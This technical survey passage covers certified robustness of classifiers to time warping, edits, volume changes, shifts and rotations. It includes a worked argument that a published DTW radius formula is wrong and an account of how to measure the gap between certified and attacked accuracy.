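In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first certificate stated in terms of DTW distance. It applies to anomaly detectors, which score a stretch of readings and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The smoothed detector adds random noise to many copies of the series, scores each copy, and compares the median score with the threshold. A few extreme scores hardly affect the median but could distort an average.

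The familiar smoothing formula then gives an l2 radius. If a share q of the noisy copies falls on the same side of the threshold as the median, the verdict stays the same for every series within

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(q).

The defaults are σ = 0.5 for the noise, 1,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001. As in the earlier brightness example, even a unanimous vote of this size gives a radius of only 2.46σ, so r can't exceed about 1.23.

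The next step uses the *Keogh envelope*, a band around the original series x. At each time i, the band's upper edge U_i and lower edge L_i are the highest and lowest readings of x between times i − w and i + w. If a series is a pure warp of x within the window, each of its readings equals a reading of x at most w steps away, so it stays inside the band. A reading outside the band increases the squared DTW distance by at least the square of its distance from the band. The square root of the sum of these squares, called the *Keogh lower bound*, is therefore never larger than the DTW distance.

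The certificate follows in three steps:

1. The noisy vote certifies every series within l2 distance r of x.
2. Among all series outside that ball, the program finds the smallest possible Keogh lower bound, e.
3. A series with a DTW distance below e also has a lower bound below e, so it can't be outside the ball. Its verdict is therefore safe.

The result depends on how much room the band leaves. Write Δ_i for the *slack* at time i, the larger of U_i − x_i and x_i − L_i. A series can move by Δ_i at every step without leaving the band, which takes it to an l2 distance of

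R = √( Σ Δ_i² ).

If R is at least r, the band reaches or passes the edge of the ball, and the certified DTW radius is zero. With a slack of 0.2 at each of 50 steps, R is 1.41, which is too large for any vote with the default settings to certify anything. Reducing the slack to 0.15 lowers R to 1.06, which makes a certificate possible.

This gets harder with more readings, because the limit on the slack depends on their number. For one sensor channel and 50 steps, the root-mean-square slack must be below 0.174. The Mars rover dataset in the experiments has 55 channels, which lowers the limit to 0.023.

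### An error in the radius formula

For r greater than R, the theorem that Liu and colleagues state gives the radius

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest slack at any step. This formula is wrong. The smallest Keogh lower bound outside the ball is r − R, which is smaller than e unless all the slack is at a single step.

The mistake is in the full proof in the appendix. A series has to leave the band to reach distance r from x. The proof moves it to the edge of the band at every step, then puts all the remaining movement on the step with the most slack. Spreading that remaining movement over all the steps, in proportion to their slack, takes the series just as far from x but keeps it closer to the band. With a slack of 0.15 at each of 50 steps, the proof moves one reading 0.49 outside the band. If every reading instead goes 0.024 outside, the series reaches the same l2 distance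 with a Keogh lower bound of 0.17. No series can reach that distance with a smaller lower bound, because its l2 distance from x is at most R plus its lower bound.

| Slack at every step | R | Published formula | Corrected radius, r − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.13 | 0.88 |

The following pair of series shows that the theorem itself is false, not only that its proof fails. Let x alternate between 0 and 0.15 for 49 steps and then repeat its last value. Let y be the same series delayed by one step, with the readings from the 2nd to the 49th changed from 0 to -0.028 and from 0.15 to 0.178. The DTW distance between x and y is at most 0.19, well within the published radius of 0.49. But they differ by 0.178 at 48 steps, so their l2 distance is 1.233, just beyond the certified 1.232. Suppose a detector's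 score rises steadily along the straight line from x to y and crosses the threshold at distance 1.232. Its smoothed version then classifies x and y differently, although the theorem guarantees the same result.

The rest of the method is still valid, so replacing the formula with r − R gives a valid certificate. Both formulas are positive exactly when r exceeds R, so the correction doesn't change which inputs have a certificate. For series of 50 steps, the correction can shrink a certified radius by a factor of up to √50, or about seven.

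Two further errors affect the text more than the method. The published definition of DTW requires exactly T pairs, which would allow only the alignment (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and make DTW equal to the l2 distance. Another appendix gives a supposedly conservative formula for other norms, but for the alternating series, which always lies on an edge of its own band, it gives a radius of 1.23, even further from the correct 0.17.

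### What the detectors achieved

Liu and colleagues tested three existing detectors, COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS, with a DTW window of four steps. The F1 score below combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies that the detector finds. A perfect score is 1. The radii come from the published formula.

| Data and detector | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Average radius | Largest radius | Share with a certificate |
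|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite telemetry (SMAP), COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 0.816 | 51.1% |
| Mars rover (MSL), COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 0.534 | 55.9% |
| Mars rover (MSL), DeepSVDDTS | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.123 | 2.347 | 73.9% |
| Computer servers (SMD), DeepSVDDTS | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.255 | 2.318 | 93.9% |
| Space weather (SWAN), TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.013 | 0.451 | 10.6% |
| Water quality, DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.189 | 0.540 | 99.5% |
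| Card payments, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 0.450 | 99.9% |

The last column includes every input with a radius above zero, whether or not the verdict is correct, so it is not certified accuracy. On card payments the smoothed detector is useless, with an F1 score of 0.003, yet nearly all its verdicts have certificates. Liu and colleagues also calculated a certified F1 score, which counts only anomalies that the detector provably still finds. For the satellite data with noise of 1.0, this score was about 0.5 at a DTW distance of 0.2, compared with an ordinary F1 score of 0.961. The true certified score is probably lower, because the calculation relies on the published radii.

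Some of the reported radii are too large even for the published formula, which never gives more than r. With the stated settings, r is at most 1.23, but the largest radii for DeepSVDDTS are 2.347, 2.318 and 2.242. With noise of 0.1, the limit is 0.25, and COUTA exceeds it on three of five datasets, reaching 0.473. All these values are below twice the limit, so an extra factor of two in the code could explain them, as could settings that differ from the published ones. If r itself is too large, the shares of certified inputs are also too high.

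Longer series and wider windows weakened the certificates, as expected from the role of R. For COUTA on the server data, widening the DTW window from 2 to 10 steps lowered the share with a certificate from 82.8% to 71.1% for series of 50 readings, and from 48.5% to 33.3% for series of 200.

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with perturbations of up to 1.0 in DTW. On one UCR dataset, its F1 score fell from 0.682 to 0.084. Under attack, it scored 0.761 with ordinary l2 smoothing and 0.948 with the new method. A certificate is calculated from a verdict and can't improve it, so the gain over l2 smoothing must come from other differences between the two defences, such as the median or the step that removes noise before scoring. The perturbation limit was also far above COUTA's average certified radius, which was between 0.02 and 0.23 on every dataset, so the scores under attack are test results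 and not guarantees.

The certificates cover only warps within the window. With a window of four steps and one reading per minute, a five-minute delay is outside the guarantee, even if the series is otherwise identical. Real delays also bring in readings from before the start of the series, but DTW must still match the first readings of the two series with each other. Each certificate also applies to a single stretch of 50 readings, whereas a running detector judges a sequence of overlapping stretches. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) addresses this last problem for a classifier at CERN.

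### Certificates on statistical features

*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) introduces TSA-STAT, which instead treats two series as similar if summary statistics such as their means and standard deviations are close. Used as an attack on two sets of movement data from phones and wearable sensors, it made networks output the attacker's chosen label in at least 70% of cases under most of the tested conditions.

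The proof covers only the addition of a constant μ to every reading in a channel, because it compares votes under noise centred on zero with votes under noise centred on μ. This is the counterpart of a brightness change in a picture, and it could describe a badly calibrated sensor. The stated certificate is much broader. It is supposed to guarantee the same label for every series whose mean in each channel is within δ of the original's. A classifier with that guarantee could not tell a heartbeat from no heartbeat, because 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 has the same mean as a flat line at 0.2.

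Even for constant offsets, the published formula is wrong because it multiplies by the covariance matrix of the noise where it should multiply by the inverse. The proof depends on how far apart two normal distributions are, and more noise should bring them closer together, but in the published formula δ shrinks as the noise grows. Dong and colleagues quote the earlier bound on which the theorem builds, which has the noise variance in the numerator, so the radius grows with the noise.

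For a single channel and a variance of 0.1, the error makes δ at least ten times too large. In one experiment with this variance and 1,000 samples, Belkhouja and Doppa report that about 28% of series had a δ of 1 or more. With the correct formula, a vote of 999 to 1 gives a δ of at most 0.81. Their program also uses the observed vote shares without a confidence bound, so its certificates have no stated error probability. The published curves are best read as rough measures of stability under noise.

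### Inserted and deleted readings

Sensors and networks sometimes drop a reading or send it twice. The *edit distance* between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies a classifier against a limited number of such edits by taking a vote over its predictions on copies of the input with randomly deleted elements.

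A short calculation shows why random deletion helps. Suppose each element has a 90% chance of deletion, and an edited sequence differs from the original by r edits. With probability at least 0.9^r, deletion removes every element involved in the edits, leaving identical copies of the two sequences. The remaining copies could all change their vote, so a label that had 95% of the vote keeps at least

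0.95 − (1 − 0.9^r).

This is 54% after five edits and 48% after six, so the label is safe for up to five. Even a label with the entire vote would be safe for only six edits. Deleting more elements raises the limit but leaves the classifier less of the sequence to use. *RS-Del* derives separate certificates for different sets of permitted edits. It bounds the vote directly because the geometry of edit distance makes the usual Neyman–Pearson argument impractical.

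The edit and DTW certificates suit different faults. Moving the peak of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 one step later takes two edits: inserting a 0 before the peak and deleting one after it. Tiny noise on 50 readings counts as 50 edits but hardly changes the DTW distance. Edit distance therefore suits sequences of exact symbols, such as the bytes of a program, and sensors whose main fault is lost data.

### Volume, speed and pitch

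*Certification of Semantic Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) certifies a speech classifier against changes in volume. A change of β decibels multiplies every sample by 10^(β/20). Rounding the result to 16-bit integers adds small errors, which the method handles with the same nested vote it uses for interpolation errors.

They tested it on 100 one-second recordings of spoken words. The original network recognised 94, and the smoothed classifier recognised 51. For those 51, the median certified change was 1.96 decibels, with quartiles of 0.75 and 3.12 decibels. The median corresponds to multiplying the sound wave by 1.25. Moving a microphone from 1 metre to 1.25 metres away in the open air makes the sound quieter by about the same factor. The paper also gives the median and quartiles as 1.09, 1.25 and 1.43 decibels, but these are the multiplication factors.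 The upper quartile is slightly outside the ±3 decibel range for which Fischer and colleagues had measured the rounding error. Each certificate took 138 seconds and 40,000 network runs.

No published certificate seems to cover changes in the speed or pitch of a recording. A speed change is a uniform stretch with one parameter, so the image methods should apply in principle. But at 16,000 samples a second, a 1% change moves the end of a one-second recording by 160 samples, and the value at a position near the end can rise and fall many times as the speed varies over that range. The verifier would have to split the range into many small pieces and also bound the conversion of sound into a spectrum. Changing pitch without changing length takes more elaborate processing and has no comparably simple formula.

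### Where attacks and tests are ahead

For some distances between time series, attacks are far more developed than useful guarantees. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, measure distance by how much of the signal moves along the time axis and how far. Moving a peak of height 1 by three steps gives a distance of 3, whereas the DTW distance can stay at zero. Their attack on heart traces succeeded every time against one convolutional network once the limits on the perturbation were loose enough. They also adapted a smoothing certificate from images as a defence. It recovered some accuracy, but they concluded that it was too limited in many cases and that time series need a stronger method designed for them.

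Exhaustive testing can measure exact robustness to very small changes in timing. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, studied a network that receives speech as counts of events in 5-millisecond intervals. For 100 recordings, he tried all 725,070 ways of moving a single count to a neighbouring interval. The network originally classified 84 of the recordings correctly, but at least one move caused an error in 13 of these, so its exact worst-case accuracy for this set of moves is 71%. A random move, by contrast, slightly raised expected accuracy, from 84.00% to 84.54%, because some moves corrected the network's original errors.

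The complete test also finds vulnerable recordings that an attack trying only some of the moves can miss. Five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful moves, and in some others harmful moves were very rare. A search that used the network's gradients to try the most promising moves first had to go through 73% of all moves on the correctly classified recordings before it found all 13 vulnerable recordings. Like the test of 169 whole-pixel shifts, this is a proof for a finite set and does not cover larger changes. A real change in speaking rhythm shifts many events at once, and each recording has roughly 26 million pairs of moves, compared with about 7,250 single moves.

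## Models that are invariant by design

The methods described so far certify a finished model one input at a time. The alternative is to build the model so that a transformation provably can't change its output for any input, which removes the need to run a verifier afterwards.

A model f is *invariant* to a set of transformations if f(t·x) = f(x) for every input x and every t in the set, where t·x is the transformed input. It is *equivariant* if its output transforms along with the input, so that f(t·x) = t·f(x). For example, when a photograph of a cat shifts, the model's label should stay the same (invariance), but an outline it draws around the cat should shift with the photograph (equivariance).

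The constructions below require the transformations to form a *group*, which means that applying any two in a row has the same effect as a single transformation in the set, and each can be undone by one in the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, but rotations between −10 and 10 degrees don't, because two rotations of 10 degrees make one of 20.

### Averaging and standard poses

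Any model h becomes invariant to a finite group with n members if a program averages its scores over all transformed copies of the input:

F(x) = (1/n) Σ h(t·x), with the sum over all t in the group.

Transforming the input by s gives F(s·x) = (1/n) Σ h(t·s·x). As t runs through the group, t·s also takes each value in the group once, so the sum has the same terms in a different order and F(s·x) = F(x).

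The second construction moves every input to a standard pose before the model h runs. If the rule γ gives all transformed copies of an input the same pose, then γ(s·x) = γ(x), so h(γ(s·x)) = h(γ(x)).

Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, combine the two for point clouds. They subtract the average position of the points, which removes any shift, and then rotate the cloud so that its directions of greatest spread lie along the axes. Each axis could still point either way, so they run the model on all the remaining poses and average the scores.

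Both proofs need transformations that compose exactly. Rotations of point clouds do, apart from rounding, because they only multiply coordinates. So do circular shifts by whole pixels and quarter turns of a square image. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) points out that quarter turns only rearrange the pixels. Averaging over 36 rotations of an image in steps of 10 degrees doesn't give exact invariance, because interpolated rotations don't compose exactly, and the proofs also fail if the transformation crops the image.

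### Why convolutional networks are not shift-invariant

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so shifting the image shifts the filter responses. Averaging the responses over all positions then removes the effect of the shift. But most networks also *subsample* to save computation, for example by keeping only every second response. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* gives the example of a network whose layers together subsample by a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 shifts. In five networks, a one-pixel shift changed the top label for 5% to 14% of images when the images were crops of photographs, and for up to about 30% when the photographs were shrunk and placed on a larger background.

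A row of six pixels shows what subsampling does:

| Row | 1st, 3rd and 5th pixels | 2nd, 4th and 6th pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shifted by one: 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

An ordinary network always keeps the first set, so the bright pixel disappears after the shift. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, instead keep the set with the larger norm, which here gives 0, 1, 0 both before and after the shift. This rule, called *adaptive polyphase sampling*, puts the sampling grid in a standard pose. On ImageNet, it raised the share of images that kept their label under a random circular shift from 80.4% to 100%, while blurring before subsampling reached at most 87.9%. Adaptive polyphase sampling also raised accuracy on unshifted images by two points.

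The guarantee does not hold when two sets have equal norms. In a version that also blurred the responses slightly, such ties affected 10 of 50,000 images. Invariance also does not guarantee correct labels. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned CIFAR-10 images upside down, shifting an image still never changed the label their network gave it, but only 45% of the labels were correct.

Shifts by half a pixel require interpolation, and there the rule is no longer exact. Michaeli and Soudry compared it with their own alias-free transformer, which filters out detail too fine for the sampling grid:

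| ImageNet model | Clean accuracy | Same label, whole-pixel shift | Same label, half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| With polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% |
| Alias-free transformer | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% |

With polyphase sampling, worst-case accuracy equals clean accuracy, as the proof implies. The alias-free model does better on half-pixel shifts, but its 99.4% is a test result, not a proven guarantee. Michaeli and Soudry could have made the invariance exact with polynomial activation functions, but these reduced accuracy too much.

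All the shifts in the table are circular. When a real camera moves, new scenery appears at the border, and its effect spreads inwards through the layers. In Chaman and Dokmanić's test with cropped shifts on CIFAR-10, the same ResNet-18 design that was 100% consistent under circular shifts was 95.1% consistent, compared with 90.8% for the ordinary network. Shifman and Weiss tested a network designed for invariance to circular shifts. For 2.7% of images, at least one cropped shift of one pixel changed the network's label, and for 12.3%, at least one shift of up to nine pixels changed it.

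Their fix also puts the input into a standard pose. A program scores every smaller crop within the picture by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the camera moves slightly, the same crop usually still scores highest, and the network receives identical pixels. With the DINOv2 model, a one-pixel shift could change 6.6% of labels before the fix and 1.2% after it, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

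The guarantee holds on average over pictures but not for any single picture, because the area just outside the frame might contain a crop with a higher score. Suppose there are 85 crop positions in each direction, which fits the published bounds, and the best crop is equally likely to be at any position. Shifts of up to one pixel bring 87 positions per direction into view, of which 83 are in every shifted picture. The same crop is therefore selected every time with a probability of at least (83/87)², or 91%.

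### Stability under small deformations

Many changes, such as a slight bend in a handwritten stroke, cannot be described by a small group of transformations. Full invariance to every smooth deformation would be undesirable, since enough small bends turn one digit into another. A more modest aim is for small deformations to change a model's internal features only slightly.

Shift-invariant features can fail this test badly. The strengths of the frequencies in a sound don't depend on when it starts, but a 1% stretch moves a 100 Hz tone by 1 Hz and a 10,000 Hz tone by 100 Hz. If each tone is a few hertz wide, the higher tone no longer overlaps with its original position. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, solves this with *wavelets*, short wave-like filters that cover wider frequency bands at higher frequencies. The scattering transform S filters the signal with wavelets, takes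 absolute values, repeats both steps on the results, and then averages everything over a window of width 2^J.

Let τ(x) be the displacement at point x, so that the deformed signal is f_τ(x) = f(x − τ(x)). For features with fewer than m rounds of filtering, Mallat proves that

‖S(f_τ) − S(f)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖f‖ · (2^−J · |τ| + L · |∇τ| + |Hτ|).

|τ| is the largest displacement, |∇τ| the largest local stretch and |Hτ| the fastest change in the stretch. L is a logarithmic factor of at least 1. A pure shift affects only the first term, which shrinks as the window widens. The theorem requires the displacement to be twice continuously differentiable, with a local stretch of at most one half. These conditions exclude tears, such as the one at the edge of a cup moving across a wall.

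Suppose a linear classifier applied to the features separates two classes by a margin of 0.5, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2. The label cannot change if the features move by less than 0.5/2 = 0.25. For a signal of norm 10, m = 4 and a uniform stretch of 1%, a version of the theorem for signals of limited extent bounds this movement by C · 4 · 10 · 0.01 = 0.4C. This certifies the label only if C is below 0.625, but the theorem proves only that some constant C exists. A certificate would need a numerical value for C and a proof for sampled images, since the theorem covers continuous signals.

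For additive noise, Mallat's result has no unknown constant, because the features change by no more than the signal does. The label in the same example is therefore certified against any change with an l2 norm below 0.25. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) extends the stability result to other norms and to rotation-invariant features, but it also bounds changes in the features.

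### Extending a certificate by symmetry

Invariance alone doesn't protect against noise, and a noise certificate alone covers only a small ball. But if an invariant model gives one label to every input in a certified set, it also gives that label to every transformed copy of those inputs. Schuchardt and Günnemann use this to extend smoothing certificates for point clouds. Their smoothed classifier takes a vote of the base model's predictions on copies of the point cloud with random noise added to the coordinates. The noise has no preferred direction, so the vote keeps the base model's invariance to rotations and shifts.

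For shifts, the extended certificate has a simple form. Let Δ contain the movement of each point and Δ̄ the average movement. The label is safe if

‖Δ − Δ̄‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Δ̄ is subtracted from every point's movement. Suppose 1,024 points all move 0.1 to the right. The l2 distance is √1024 · 0.1 = 3.2, far beyond the ordinary radius of 0.23 for σ = 0.1 and p_A = 0.99. But once the average is subtracted, nothing remains, so the label is safe at any distance. One point could also move a further 0.2 on its own without leaving the certified set.

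For rotations, the program rotates the changed cloud to match the original as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. In tests with added noise, the ordinary certificate covered almost no clouds after a rotation of 2 degrees, while the extended one covered nearly the same share at every angle up to 10 degrees. Schuchardt and Günnemann also derived the strongest certificate that follows from p_A and the invariance. It equals the simple one for shifts. For rotations it is strictly stronger in theory, but it certified no additional clouds in this test.

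The same reasoning applies to quarter turns of flat images, which they did not treat. If the image is square and the rotation centre is its exact middle, a rotation by 100 degrees equals an interpolated rotation by 10 degrees followed by an exact quarter turn. A certificate from −45 to 45 degrees therefore covers the full circle if the model is invariant to quarter turns. The verifier then has to check only a quarter of the angle range, but if the invariance comes from averaging, it has to handle four copies of the network at once.

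Schuchardt and colleagues extend the idea to outputs that should change with the input. When a molecule rotates, for example, the predicted forces on its atoms should rotate with it. They therefore rotate the prediction back before comparing it with the original, and require t⁻¹·f(t·x′) to stay close to f(x) for every rotation t and every x′ near x. For an equivariant model, t⁻¹·f(t·x′) = t⁻¹·t·f(x′) = f(x′), so an ordinary certificate for small input changes is enough.

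In tests of a smoothed force predictor on eight molecules, the average certified limit on the change in the predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average error. The limit held for rotations of any size, but for other movements only up to 2 femtometres, about the size of an atomic nucleus.

### Networks that learn to align time series

A standard pose for time series would undo differences in timing before classification. If a warp only repeats readings, deleting consecutive repeats achieves this, so 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 both become 0, 1, 0. The invariance is exact, but the method discards all information about duration, and even slight noise makes repeated readings differ, so they are no longer deleted.

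In *Temporal Transformer Networks* (2019), Lohit, Wang and Turaga train a small network to choose a warp for each series and pass the warped series to a classifier. The design guarantees that the warp keeps the readings in order, but not that two differently timed copies of a series end up aligned. On recordings of hand movements, random changes of speed and starting time lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 78.3% with this network, and from 81.7% to 70.4% without it.

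Another of their experiments shows that the network isn't invariant. It had to distinguish bumps centred at 0.45 from bumps centred at 0.55, and it learned to move the two classes further apart. A warp-invariant model could not have distinguished them, because a warp can turn one kind of bump into the other. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (Martinez Lopez, 2023) uses warps with exact inverses, but invertibility doesn't ensure that the network picks the right warp. A learned aligner therefore needs a certificate, as any other network does, and the certificate has to cover the aligner and the classifier together.

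### When to choose invariance

Exact invariance can't be limited to a chosen angle. A model that is invariant to 30-degree turns is also invariant to half turns, because six 30-degree turns make a half turn. The standard example is again the 6 and the 9, because a model that is invariant to half turns must mislabel one of them. A certificate for a particular 6, however, can cover only turns of up to 30 degrees. Schuchardt and colleagues contrast digits with cell nuclei under a microscope, whose orientation carries no meaning.

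Invariance by design suits tasks where the symmetry is exact, any amount of the transformation can occur, and the label never depends on pose. Molecules meet all three conditions, as do many scanned objects that can arrive in any orientation. Even then, a model without built-in symmetry may be more accurate, as Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge. A certificate over a stated range is better suited to a car's camera that tilts by a few degrees, because the range is limited, rotating the image requires interpolation and so isn't exact, and an arrow on a road sign changes its meaning when it turns far enough.

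## Judging how tight a certificate is

A certified accuracy doesn't show whether the uncertified inputs are vulnerable or only hard to verify. In the CIFAR-10 rotation test, Cohen and colleagues certified 65 images and left nine other correctly classified ones without a proof. Balunović and colleagues had earlier attacked the same network and found errors for 10.8% of the correctly classified images, or 8 out of 74. The percentages are consistent with both groups using the same 100 test images, so eight of the nine almost certainly have an angle at which the network fails. That leaves one image unresolved and puts the true worst-case accuracy at 65% or 66%.

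### Measuring three accuracies

The same comparison works for any certificate:

1. Fix the transformation family, its range, the interpolation and padding, the test images, and the classifier, which may be a single network or a vote.
2. Measure clean accuracy on those images.
3. Search the range for a parameter that causes an error on each image, using the strongest search available and including the untransformed image. The share of images with no error is the accuracy under attack.
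4. Run the verifier on every correctly classified image and calculate certified accuracy.

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the results of step 4 (the lower bound) and step 3 (the upper bound). *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) gives the same two bounds for small pixel changes, but it calls the lower bound, the share that a verifier proves, "empirical robust accuracy". This can mislead because Li and colleagues use that phrase for the upper bound, accuracy under attack.

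Papers on pixel changes now routinely report all three figures, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does, but papers on geometric changes often omit one. Yang and colleagues report clean accuracy, certified accuracy and time, so clean accuracy is the only published upper bound on their networks' robust accuracy.

If an attack finds an error on a certified image, the attack and the verifier may use different padding, the verifier may have a bug, or a probabilistic certificate may be one of the few that fail. Rounding can also be the cause. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) searched along lines between images and found pairs of nearby points with different labels, where the certificate of one should have covered the other. This happened because the proofs assumed exact arithmetic, while the networks ran with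 rounded numbers.

### Finding the source of a gap

Only images with neither a certificate nor a known error contribute to the gap. Four changes help to explain them:

| Change | If the gap shrinks | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Split the range into smaller pieces | The bounds over wide pieces were too loose | The verifier is too weak, or the images have real errors |
| Use a tighter verifier | The bounds inside the network were too loose | The relaxation contains mislabelled extras, or the images have real errors |
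| Take more samples per vote | The confidence bound was the limit | The votes are too divided |
| Search harder for errors | The attack had missed some | The images may be robust, so the proof needs work |

Splitting is usually the easiest way to improve a deterministic certificate, and it closed the gap in the earlier MNIST rotation test. But further splitting can stop helping, as it did for FGV at 23% on the CIFAR-10 network. Super-DeepG certified 65% for the same network, so the verifier caused that plateau, not the network's errors.

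An exact verifier gives more information when it fails, because it returns a counterexample. If the counterexample includes a parameter value, we can transform the original image by that value and run the network on the result. A wrong label confirms a real error, while a correct label suggests that the relaxation is too loose there and that tighter pixel bounds, such as those in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, may help. Durand and colleagues count timeouts separately, which is useful because a timeout isn't evidence either way.

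For a vote, the first thing to calculate is the radius that a unanimous result would give, because no model can pass if that radius is smaller than the range. When the vote is divided, more samples increase the radius only slightly. In the earlier brightness example, a true share of 90% limits the radius to 0.256, however many samples the program takes.

A weak attack can also make a good certificate look loose. Li and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network against combined brightness and contrast changes of up to 40%. Its accuracy was 21.0% under random changes but 9.6% under attacks that adapted to the network. The attack also has to target the certified classifier, which may be a vote rather than a single network.

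### How much a dense grid proves

A rotation has one parameter, so 2,000 angles cover the range from −10 to 10 degrees in 0.01-degree steps. Between neighbouring angles, each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image moves by at most about 0.004 pixels. With a grid this fine, one can reasonably ask what a certificate could add beyond testing each angle.

A finer grid may add little in practice. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared a grid of 2,000 points with its own search method, GeoRobust, which used about 244 points per image. The two gave the same accuracy in all five tests of rotation or scaling on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If GeoRobust had missed many errors between its points, the finer grid should have found some of them.

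Testing a grid of angles proves robustness between them only if there is also a limit on how fast the network's output can change, as with DeepG's correction for single pixels. Suppose the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score changes by at most L per degree, and the tested angles are h degrees apart. A margin above L·h/2 at every tested angle then proves robustness over the whole range. With h = 0.01 and L = 20, margins above 0.1 are enough. But for a whole network, finding the smallest valid L is NP-hard, and limits that are easy to calculate are usually far too large.

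The case for grids is much weaker when transformations are combined. For an ImageNet network with rotation, scaling and shifts in two directions, Wang and colleagues used a grid of 100,000 points, which took 251 seconds per image. Even spacing would give only about 18 values per parameter, with gaps of 2.4 degrees in rotation and 2.6 pixels in each shift. Matching the density of the 2,000-point grid in all four parameters would take 1.6 × 10¹³ points.

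Testing each change separately is no substitute for testing them together. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on coarse grids. The network's accuracy was 91.6% for contrast changes of up to 40% and 58.4% for brightness changes of up to 40%, but 0.0% for the two combined.

A grid cannot cover pixel noise, because every pixel value becomes a parameter. Li and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 56.8% accurate under attack with rotations of up to 10 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%. Adding noise with an l2 norm of at most 0.05, which is too small to see, lowered this to 29.6%. For their smoothed classifier, the certified share fell only from 70.2% to 64.2%.

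Certificates also require a lot of computation when there are many parameters. But a verifier that divides the parameter range too coarsely just fails to produce a proof, whereas a grid that is too coarse overestimates worst-case accuracy without any sign that it has done so. For one parameter and a known image, a dense grid may well estimate worst-case accuracy better than a loose certificate does, although it still can't rule out an error between grid points.

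### What GeoRobust guarantees

GeoRobust searches for the combination of parameters with the lowest margin. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works on large models. It starts with one box that covers the whole parameter range and measures the margin at the centre. It then picks boxes that are large, and therefore little explored, or that have a low margin at the centre. It cuts these into thirds, measures the margin at the new centres, and repeats.

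The method has a convergence theorem. With n parameters and T rounds, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n),

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin after rescaling every parameter range to length 1. The theorem is sound, but nobody knows K for these networks. The rate is also slow. With four parameters and the 150 rounds that Wang and colleagues allowed, the limit is 0.285K. Reducing it to 0.01K would take about 100 million rounds.

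GeoRobust bases its "verified" label on measured slopes rather than on this theorem. The program finds the box with the lowest measured margin, then subtracts from that margin the largest slope seen so far multiplied by the size of the box. If the result is positive, it counts the image as verified. This is a valid proof only if the box contains the true minimum and the margin is nowhere steeper inside it than the measured slope, and the program checks neither condition.

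GeoRobust can report a picture as verified when it is not. Suppose a network labels a picture correctly at every angle from −10 to 10 degrees except between 2.34 and 2.36. Its margin is 0.5 at most angles, starts to fall at 2.33, reaches −0.5 at 2.35, and is back to 0.5 at 2.37. In the tests with one parameter, GeoRobust could cut the range into at most 3⁵ = 243 boxes, and it used 244 queries on average, so it searched practically all of them. The box centres closest to the error are at 2.30 and 2.39 degrees. GeoRobust would therefore measure a margin of 0.5 at every centre and a slope of zero, and would report the picture as verified. A dip this sharp would be unusual, but only a proof can rule it out.

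Wang and colleagues report that GeoRobust outperforms TSS on CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, with 74.8% against 70.6%, but the GeoRobust figure is an estimate, while the TSS figure is a certificate. The two figures probably also describe different classifiers. The TSS certificate applies to a classifier that takes a vote over many copies of each image, whereas the GeoRobust test almost certainly used single runs of the base network, because it took only 0.72 seconds per image. Voting over 1,000 copies at each query would have required about 340,000 network runs a second.

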